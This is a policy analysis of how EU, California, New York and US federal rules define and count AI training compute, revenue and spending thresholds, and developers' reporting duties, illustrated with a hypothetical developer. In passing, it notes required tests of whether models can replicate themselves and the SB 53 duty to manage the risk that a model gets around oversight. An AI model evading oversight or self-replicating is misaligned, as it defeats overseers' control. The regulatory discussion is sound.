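**Fine-tuning for safe behavior.** Compute used to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests very likely counts, because the annex includes any compute that directly updates the parameters. A developer could argue otherwise, since Recital 111 refers to methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" and refusal training has the opposite aim. Compute used to train a safety filter that runs beside the model as a separate program would not count, because that training does not update the model's parameters.

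### Estimating the total

The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate training compute and describes two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and their utilization.

All operations count equally, whatever their precision. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer has to use the peak speed for the precision it trained with, or its estimate could be off by a factor of two.

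The architecture-based method counts the operations that the training requires in principle. For many large language models, the total is approximately:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from the operations done per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In one of the annex's examples, the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

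This formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if we count 37 billion parameters, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but 6.0 × 10^25 if we count all 671 billion, well above it. The formula also covers only ordinary training on a fixed dataset, so developers need separate estimates for generating synthetic data and for the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning.

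The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgment, to within 30% of the reported figure. Developers with good logs should be able to manage this. A developer that knew only that its chips ran at between 15% and 35% of peak speed, the range Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, could not. The margin matters most near a threshold, because a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. With this much possible error, the second significant figure in a notification means little. Providers also have to document their assumptions and the uncertainty, so the AI Office can see where the error might come from.

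### Checking a declared figure

Erben and colleagues discuss ways for a regulator to check a reported compute figure, including comparing an estimate based on chip-hours with one based on the model's architecture. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, and the architecture-based estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two agree if the chips ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak speed, which is plausible.

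The comparison is a limited check because the developer supplies the chip-hours, parameters and tokens, and could adjust them all together to mislead the AI Office. It works best for pre-training. The newer parts of the total are the hardest to check, because a regulator cannot easily work out how many synthetic samples a developer threw away or how many attempts its model made in reinforcement learning.

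Comparing estimates also doesn't reveal training runs that the developer never declared. The other methods in the study are protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Erben and colleagues call for standard ways of measuring compute, which the documentation rules also lack, and propose regular reviews of the threshold.

### The shorter rule in California and New York

California and New York count both integer and floating-point operations toward the 10^26 threshold that defines a frontier model. The total must include compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer.

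The EU and the states therefore agree on how to count most of the compute used to train or modify a model's parameters, including after release. They differ mainly on the compute used around training. The state rule doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or evaluations. It lists what the total must include, but that list may not be complete, so a court could decide that generating synthetic data is part of training. On a narrower reading, only the listed items count. If a model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 3 × 10^25 to generate its synthetic data, the choice of reading determines whether it is a frontier model.

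The states also set no margin of error or method of estimation. They need less detail than the EU because developers do not have to report their cumulative training compute. Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold and did not specify which stages of training to add up.

Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a small company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not become one. The law has no one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model.

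### The invented developer under both rules

Suppose the hypothetical developer's final run of 10^27 FLOP consisted of pre-training, reinforcement learning and some fine-tuning for safe behavior. Its experiments took 4 × 10^27 FLOP and included generating synthetic data. Most of that data stayed private, and generating the private portion took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At the 10^12 FLOP per token assumed for its finished model, that is enough to generate 300 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept one in ten.

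| Activity | FLOP | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^26 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10^26 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning for safe behavior | 5 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | 3 × 10^26 | Counts | Unclear |
| Synthetic data the developer published | 1 × 10^26 | Does not count | Unclear |
| Training reward models | 1 × 10^26 | Does not count | Unclear |
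| Other experiments | 3.5 × 10^27 | Does not count | Does not count |
| Safety research | 5 × 10^26 | Does not count | Does not count |
| Serving customers and internal agents | 4.5 × 10^27 | Does not count | Does not count |
| Cumulative training compute | | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^27 on the narrow reading |

The developer would report 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to the Commission, 130 times the EU threshold. This is 30% more than the 1.0 × 10^27 in the previous section's documentation form, which covered a model with no synthetic data. The allowed margin of error is as large as the compute counted for private synthetic data.

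The EU total covers 13% of the developer's compute for the year. It includes only 7.5% of the experiments, since nearly all of them influenced the model only through what the researchers learned. It also includes the 5 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning for safe behavior but excludes the safety research, which used ten times as much compute.

The total would therefore barely reflect changes in the developer's priorities. Doubling its fine-tuning for safe behavior would raise the total by about 4%, and so would using the same amount of extra compute for pre-training.

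Counting safety training toward the total could slightly discourage it near a threshold. A model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model in California, but another 3 × 10^24 operations of safety training would make it one. Excluding safety training would be worse, because regulators would have to decide which training counts as safety, and developers just above the threshold would have a reason to relabel other training as safety training. Counting all training regardless of purpose avoids both problems, but the total then doesn't show how much compute the developer used for each purpose.

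## Compute, cost and revenue thresholds in US state laws

California's and New York's AI laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and they impose several more duties on those whose revenue the year before was above $500 million. New York's legislature first passed a test based on training cost. A federal bill from July 2026 would use three years of spending instead.

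### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

SB 53 applies its threshold of 10^26 operations only to foundation models, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general outputs and has a wide range of possible uses, so a model that only forecasts the weather would fall outside the law however large it was.

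The law counts the compute a company intends to use as well as what it has already used, so a company planning a run of 10^27 operations is a frontier developer from the first day of training.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with no sales can therefore qualify as large if a big company controls it, but a minority investor's revenue doesn't count. Revenue unrelated to AI also counts, so for the AI division of a big technology company, only the 10^26 compute threshold matters in practice.

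The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, which gives fast-growing companies extra time. A developer that earned $200 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

*S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, contains New York's current definitions, which repeat California's almost word for word. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the scope of the two laws identical, apart from a few qualifiers in New York's. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts the state's colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. SB 53 has no such geographical limit and may reach developers outside California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More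 Closely with California*. The difference is probably small for the big developers, whose models people use in both states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits.

In California and New York, every frontier developer must publish a short report on each frontier model it releases and report serious incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

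### A calculation that nobody has to submit

Developers decide for themselves whether they meet the thresholds, and their reports on new models don't have to include how much compute they used. New York also makes large frontier developers register, but the registration statement covers their names, addresses, owners and contact people. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to write a "coverage memorandum" that records their computing assumptions and their affiliates' revenue. The law doesn't require this memorandum, and a company that writes one can keep it private.

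A developer that calculates its compute use at 9.9 × 10^25 operations does not have to tell anyone. Unlike the EU's documentation rules, the state laws do not require developers to record a compute figure that officials could request, though New York's new AI office could use its rulemaking power to require more.

New York's registration will still reveal a little about compute. The state opened its portal on November 10, 2026, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by January 1, 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, and each company on it will have accepted that it has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations.

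A large frontier developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day to run at $2 per chip-hour, so the fine by itself is a weak deterrent. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation if a large developer doesn't publish or submit a required document.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider how early a company can tell that the law applies, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A developer can estimate its training operations early because it knows its training plan in advance, but outsiders have trouble verifying the count, as Epoch AI's wide estimated range for GPT-4.5 showed. Revenue is easier to verify, at least for companies that publish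 accounts, but a developer doesn't know its final revenue until the year is over.

### The cost test in the 2025 RAISE bill

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set thresholds for compute and cost but not for revenue. *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and had a compute cost above $100 million. The bill imposed duties only on large developers, which it defined as people or companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models.

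The bill's "compute cost" covered the final training run but not experiments or failed earlier runs. Developers would have calculated it from the average published price of cloud compute in the United States when training began, so a company that owned its chips would have used the same prices as one that rented them. The developer's assessment only had to be reasonable. As in the current law, developers would not have had to report the result.

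The bill also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. An earlier version had no minimum cost, which could have produced odd results. A commenter on a June 2025 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz imagined a hedge fund that had spent $100 million training specialized models and whose intern then distilled a very large open model for a couple of hundred dollars.

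The requirement of $100 million in total spending mattered only for companies that only distilled, because a developer with one undistilled frontier model had already passed it. A company that spent $7 million on one distilled model had trained a frontier model under the bill, but it would have needed about 15 such models to become a large developer. The distillation clause would therefore have applied mostly to companies that also trained the biggest models.

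### What 10^26 operations cost

The run of 10^26 operations in the first section cost about $139 million, on H100 chips at 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. At the same price and utilization, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^25 operations. The bill's two thresholds were thus close together for a single run, and a developer that had used more than 10^26 operations would normally have spent more than $100 million as well.

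The table shows how the cost of 10^26 operations on H100 chips changes with price and utilization.

| Price per chip-hour | At 40% utilization | At 20% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $69 million | $139 million |
| $2 | $139 million | $278 million |
| $3 | $208 million | $417 million |

At 40% utilization, the $100 million cost threshold becomes harder to reach than the 10^26-operation threshold once the price falls below $1.44 per chip-hour. Newer chips that do more operations per dollar have the same effect. If the cost per operation halved, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million, and a developer could use up to 1.44 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million. Another commenter on Zvi's post pointed out in 2025 that a run of 10^26 operations costing $99 million would fall outside the bill, and that cheaper hardware would make such runs easier.

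Whether this is a flaw depends on what the threshold is for. If lawmakers want to spare companies with modest resources, a dollar threshold works well, because it corresponds to more operations as compute gets cheaper. If they are worried about what a model can do, the threshold should not shift with the price of compute, since the same model is equally capable whether its training cost $139 million or $69 million. The amended law uses operations to determine which models it covers and revenue to determine which companies can afford the heavier duties. As a result, it covers some developers that the 2025 bill would have missed, such as a company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million.

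### Why New York replaced it

Governor Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Her opening proposal in the negotiations was nearly identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators won back some stricter provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but not the cost test.

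Hochul's approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), criticized the original bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield also describe heavy lobbying by technology companies. Her criticism concerned developers' obligations, not the criteria for which developers the law covered. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments address her concerns by aligning the act with California's law. The cost test seems to have disappeared mainly because California's law had no equivalent.

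Alignment lets a company do one calculation for both states, and Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, welcomed the change as a step toward less "patchwork policy". But revenue is a poor measure of how much a company can spend on training. City & State New York points out that many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or nothing, and that developers in countries such as China generally have lower revenue.

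The rewrite also removed the 2025 bill's rule that a company that bought the full intellectual property rights to a frontier model took over the seller's duties. The current law defines frontier developers by who trained the model, so a company that only bought a finished model does not seem to qualify.

### Three years of spending in the FRONTIER bill

The federal FRONTIER bill, which Representative Jay Obernolte sponsors, returns to spending but measures it much more broadly. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the line of 10^26 operations for frontier developers. It then adds two higher tiers, based on a company's revenue and its "AI-related development expenditures" over the preceding 36 months, again including affiliates:

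| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | Development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests to enter a tier. The lower tier's revenue test is easy to meet, since $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the annual revenue threshold in the state laws. Entry to that tier would therefore usually depend on spending. The bill also requires both sums to be measured on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could enter a tier without waiting for a new calendar year.

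Development spending includes money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. It covers the experiments that New York's cost test left out, and presumably researchers' salaries. It counts what a company has paid or incurred, however the company accounts for it. This would avoid the guesswork in Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's research compute for 2024.

A developer would have to separate this spending from the cost of serving customers, but it would not have to separate safety work from anything else. For the invented developer, compute at $2 per chip-hour would contribute the following to the sum in one year, assuming that all its internal agents work on development:

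| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final training run | $1.4 billion |
| Experiments | $5.6 billion |
| Internal AI agents | $1.4 billion |
| Safety research | $0.7 billion |
| Total | $9.0 billion (after rounding) |

If the developer closed its safety program and used all that compute for experiments, the total would still be $9.0 billion, so a regulator that saw only the total could not detect the change.

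An auditor could probably confirm the total spending figure, since the underlying costs would come largely from books that financial auditors already check at listed companies, but this would not divide the total by purpose. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER bill instead checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The bill's registration statement resembles New York's. It lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the spending figure.

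Spending on security and evaluation counts toward the threshold, so a developer could move into a higher tier by spending more on safety. A developer that had spent $990 million could reach the lower tier's $1 billion threshold by paying $10 million for outside evaluations. This would rarely change a decision, because growing companies near the threshold will soon reach it anyway.

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review all the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. This restriction is odd because the bill's criteria call for thresholds that include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. If better training methods made models dangerous at 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes in either direction,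 but the legislature has to make them. SB 53 also requires the department to align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that fits the purposes of the state law.

### Hard cases

The table applies each test to four hypothetical developers, at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization.

| Developer | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 2025 RAISE bill | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|
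| Company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, whose largest model took 9.5 × 10^25 operations | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Laboratory with no revenue that spent $1.5 billion in three years and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Frontier developer, but not large | Large developer | Frontier developer, but not large |
| Company that has only distilled someone else's frontier model, for $6.9 million | No duties | No duties | No duties |
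| Large developer that distills its own model of 10^27 operations, for $6.9 million | Duties for the original model only | Duties for both models | Duties for the original model only |

The rich company doesn't meet any of the tests because each one first requires 10^26 operations, and neither revenue nor spending matters below that. Deliberately staying under the threshold would put a developer that wants the best model at a disadvantage, since the invented developer's model took ten times as much compute. An honest miscount is more likely. Suppose a company's logs show 70 million H100-hours. That is 9.6 × 10^25 operations at 38% utilization but 1.06 × 10^26 at 42%, which would make the model a frontier model. The state laws set no margin of error for such cases, and they have no counterpart to the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

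New York's rewrite affects the laboratory without revenue more than any other developer. Its training run cost about $278 million, so the 2025 bill would have given it the same duties as the biggest companies. Under the current laws, it only has to publish the short report and disclose serious incidents. The FRONTIER bill would not put it in a higher tier either, despite its $1.5 billion in spending, because that tier also requires revenue. If the laboratory earned $20 million a year, it would pass the federal revenue test after three years but remain far below the state threshold. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53's findings, writing that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.

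For the last two cases, suppose the distilled model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train. That is 3.5 million chip-hours, or $6.9 million. The cost is above the 2025 bill's $5 million minimum, but the number of operations is only a twentieth of the current laws' threshold. A run of this size can still produce a strong model, such as DeepSeek's V3.

The 2025 bill would have made the distilled model a frontier model only if its capabilities were "similar or equivalent" to those of the original. It did not say how to measure this, so a developer could have argued that its smaller model was weaker. In 2025, Zvi asked o3-pro, an OpenAI model, how many distilled models would pass the $5 million threshold. Its answer was that probably none would at the time, but that more would later, mostly from the companies that train the largest models. An AI model's guess is weak evidence, but it fits the bill's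 design, under which companies that only distilled models had no duties until they had spent $100 million.

Under the current state laws, a large developer could keep a model trained with 10^27 operations inside the company and sell only a distilled version. It would not have to publish a report on the original, which it never released, or on the distilled model, which is too small to be a frontier model. It would still have to address the original in its safety framework, including the risks from using it internally. California encourages developers to report serious incidents with smaller models, but doesn't require them to.

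## Reports on planned training and computing clusters under the 2023 US executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required some companies to report compute figures to the federal government, including the location and computing power of their largest clusters. A computing cluster is a group of machines with links fast enough for them to work on one job together. The California and New York laws let the developers they cover keep their compute figures private.

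### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023).

The developer duties applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to. The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against such uses.

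These companies had to report any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against intruders and hackers. They also had to report who owned and held the weights of each dual-use model, and how they kept the weights secure. They had to submit red-teaming results as well. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued red-teaming guidance, these had to include the results of any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. They had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, but not how much compute or staff time it took.

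Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The requirement applied to cloud companies and individuals as well as AI developers.

Another part of section 4.2 told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for those rules.

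### Thresholds for models and clusters

The order let the Commerce Department set the technical conditions for reporting and supplied thresholds to use until it did. A developer had to report on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A cluster had to be reported if it was in a single data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

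About 100,000 H100 chips reach the order's threshold speed with 16-bit numbers, so the order covered clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month. But the order did not specify a precision, and the chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would have been below the threshold at 16-bit precision and above it at 8-bit, so its owner and the government could have disagreed about whether it was covered.

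The cluster threshold depended only on the hardware, so a cluster used entirely to serve customers would also have counted if it was fast enough to train a large model.

### The Defense Production Act as a basis for surveys

An executive order cannot by itself give the government power to demand information from private companies, so Biden based the reporting requirements for models and clusters on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and support industry for national defense. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to survey industries.

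BIS set out its case for using the act in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products, so the government needs to know how many US companies can develop the most powerful models and whether those models are reliable and secure enough for defense. BIS also wanted to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons.

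Cluster reports fit the act well because they measure industrial capacity. Red-team results are a harder case. The government needs to know whether a model it might buy is reliable, but section 4.2 also covered dangers to the general public, such as a model that can copy itself. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* discusses how far the act extends and which constitutional questions the order raised. President Trump revoked the order before any court had settled those questions.

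### The first survey

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use models. BIS later reported that it had collected the information section 4.2 called for, but did not report how many companies had answered or what they had said. The survey may have missed companies that owned a large cluster but were not developing their own models.

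Section 705 bars the government from publishing the survey answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. The public therefore learned nothing new about anyone's compute from the survey.

### The proposed quarterly rule

Under the existing regulations, companies had to report only when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent them a survey, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024). Each survey covers one point in time. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify it every quarter without first receiving a survey. BIS's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the rule as covering cloud providers as well as leading developers.

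Companies would have had to file notices by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, listing the large training runs and cluster purchases they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

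The rule required BIS to ask about the topics in the order and to ask for other information about the safety and reliability of models or about risks to national security. BIS could add further questions.

BIS also proposed changes to the thresholds:

| | Executive order, interim | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
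| Models trained on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No condition |

Sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, and chipmakers often advertise the higher speed this allows. The rule excluded sparsity, which could have doubled the reported speed, but it still did not specify the precision of the numbers.

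The proposed rule's higher network speed threshold would have excluded clusters with slower links, which are less useful for training one big model. Dropping the single-site condition would have brought more clusters under the rule. Under the order, a developer with eight data centers of 90,000 H100s each had no cluster to report, at least if it counted 16-bit operations. Under the proposed rule, the eight sites could have counted as one cluster if links of more than 300 Gbit/s joined them. The developer might still have objected that the rule refers to "data center networking", which may not include cables between distant buildings.

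Unlike the state reports and the EU documentation form, the rule covered models that companies did not plan to release. Federal officials would have learned of a large internal model months before training started.

The rule's threshold applied to a single training run, unlike the EU's cumulative count. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, and gave pre-training and fine-tuning as examples. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that it had done two runs, both below the threshold.

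### Objections to the rule

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using compute thresholds to decide who has to report (Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). Compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, since some strong models, such as DeepSeek's V3, were trained with far less compute than the threshold. The objection is much weaker for clusters, because a cluster report is supposed to measure computing power.

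The reporting burden was a smaller problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, all of them wealthy, and to take 5,000 hours a year in total. If all 15 reported, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time. That is a lot for a government survey, though the hypothetical developer would hardly notice it. When BIS asked to renew its general survey program in 2025, it estimated an average of 11 hours per response.

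Companies had better reason to worry about security. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A file with the location of every large AI cluster in the country and the protections around the most powerful models would be very valuable to foreign spies. That is a reason to collect less detail and store it securely. A cluster's total computing power would be less useful to spies than a description of its defenses.

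### The revocation and the survey power

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, in an order that rescinded many of Biden's executive orders. In another order that month, he accused Biden's AI order of imposing "burdensome government requirements" on AI companies, according to FEDweek's *White House Pushes Change of Direction in AI Policies*.

BIS had not finalized its rule by then. AGORA's entry for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a November 2024 copy, lists it as not finalized. Commerce does not appear to have adopted or formally withdrawn the rule since, but the order that told Commerce to collect the reports is no longer in force.

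The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so Commerce could in principle have sent AI companies another survey without a new law. But most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not include section 705 in its list of sections that never expire.

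Congress later moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the powers to 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. Unless Congress acted in time, the power to send mandatory surveys also expired on September 30.

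### The 2026 order on voluntary reviews

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to design a framework through which developers can voluntarily let the government examine a model before release. The government would get access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

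The 2026 order has no compute threshold. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. These tests measure danger more directly than a count of operations does, but they cover only cyber risks. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify. Developers cannot tell from their own records whether a model is covered, so they have to ask the government.

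The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the reviews could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It expects participants to face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming. It also notes that the administration has used mandatory measures as well as voluntary ones, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Neither the order nor this analysis mentions reports on clusters or planned training.

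### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but that Trump called it morally binding.

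The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could in theory decide that auditors should look at how much compute a company gives its safety teams. An auditor following the accord as written, however, would check whether the controls work.

Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both run large clusters that other AI developers use. Biden's order would have required them to report those clusters because they possessed them, regardless of who trained the models.

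### Reports from the invented developer

The hypothetical developer from the first section used 790,000 H100 chips all year. Suppose that it owned 250,000 chips in each of three data centers and 40,000 more at small sites:

| Site | Chips | Peak speed, operations per second | Cluster report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center A | 250,000 | 2.5 × 10^20 | Yes |
| Data center B | 250,000 | 2.5 × 10^20 | Yes |
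| Data center C | 250,000 | 2.5 × 10^20 | Yes |
| Small sites | 40,000 in total | 4 × 10^19 in total | No |

The reports would have shown a combined speed of 7.5 × 10^20 operations per second. An official who knew that the chips were H100s could have converted this into 750,000 chips, or about 6.6 billion chip-hours a year. The developer actually used 6.9 billion. Cluster reports would have given the government a good estimate of the developer's total compute, which is needed to calculate the share spent on safety. The EU and state rules for single models don't provide this total.

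The estimate is most accurate in chip-hours. At peak speed, the three clusters could perform 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, more than twice what all the developer's chips actually performed. The developer's safety research took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 0.35 billion chip-hours. Dividing the FLOP by the clusters' peak capacity gives a safety share of 2%, while dividing the chip-hours by the clusters' chip-hours gives 5.3%, close to the true 5%.

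Rented chips would have made the denominator of the safety share less certain. If data center C had belonged to a cloud company and held 400,000 chips, of which the developer rented 250,000, the cloud company's report would have given the building's total but not its customers' names. An official who attributed the whole building to the developer would have calculated a safety share of 4.4%, while one who left the building out would have calculated 7.9%. The rule would have covered anyone "coming into possession of" a cluster, but it did not specify whether renting part of one was enough.

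The quarterly notices would also have covered the largest training runs. If the developer planned to start its final run of 10^27 operations in data center A on September 1, it would have had to list the run in its April 15 notice, and BIS could have had answers to its questions well before the run started. If the developer also planned to train an internal model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would have had to list that run too. Together, the two runs account for 12% of the year's compute.

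The reports would not have stated a purpose for the other 88%. Officials could have worked out that the final run occupied data center A for 116 days, but not what its chips did for the rest of the year. The developer could have moved all 0.35 billion chip-hours from safety research to experiments without changing its cluster reports. The notices would have changed only if one of the new experiments used more than 10^26 operations.

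BIS could have asked how many chip-hours companies used for testing and safety research. The proposed rule's list of topics was open-ended, and BIS industry surveys usually include questions about research, investment and employment. The question would also have fit BIS's stated interest in how companies check that their models are reliable. But BIS did not propose asking it, and would have had to keep the answers confidential.

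Under the 2026 order, the developer could offer its finished model for up to 30 days of tests. Officials might learn a lot about the model's hacking skills, but the order would not require the developer to report how many chips it has.

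## Reports on the internal use of AI models

The voluntary reviews under the 2026 order take place shortly before a developer shares a model with outsiders. By then, the developer's own staff and AI agents may have used the model for months, and some models are never shared outside the company. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large frontier developers to report to the state on this internal use, but only on the risks it creates.

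In a risk report, a developer explains how its own models could cause serious harm and what it does to prevent this. In an allocation report, it would state how many chip-hours its agents used and for which purposes. Two developers with equally capable models and equally good monitoring could write identical risk reports even if one had 90% of its agents working on capabilities and the other had 50%.

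### The documents SB 53 requires

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The law's text in AGORA lists ten topics for the framework, two of which concern internal use. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law does not define "extensively", so a developer could define it by a number of agents or chip-hours, or by a vague phrase such as "company-wide access".

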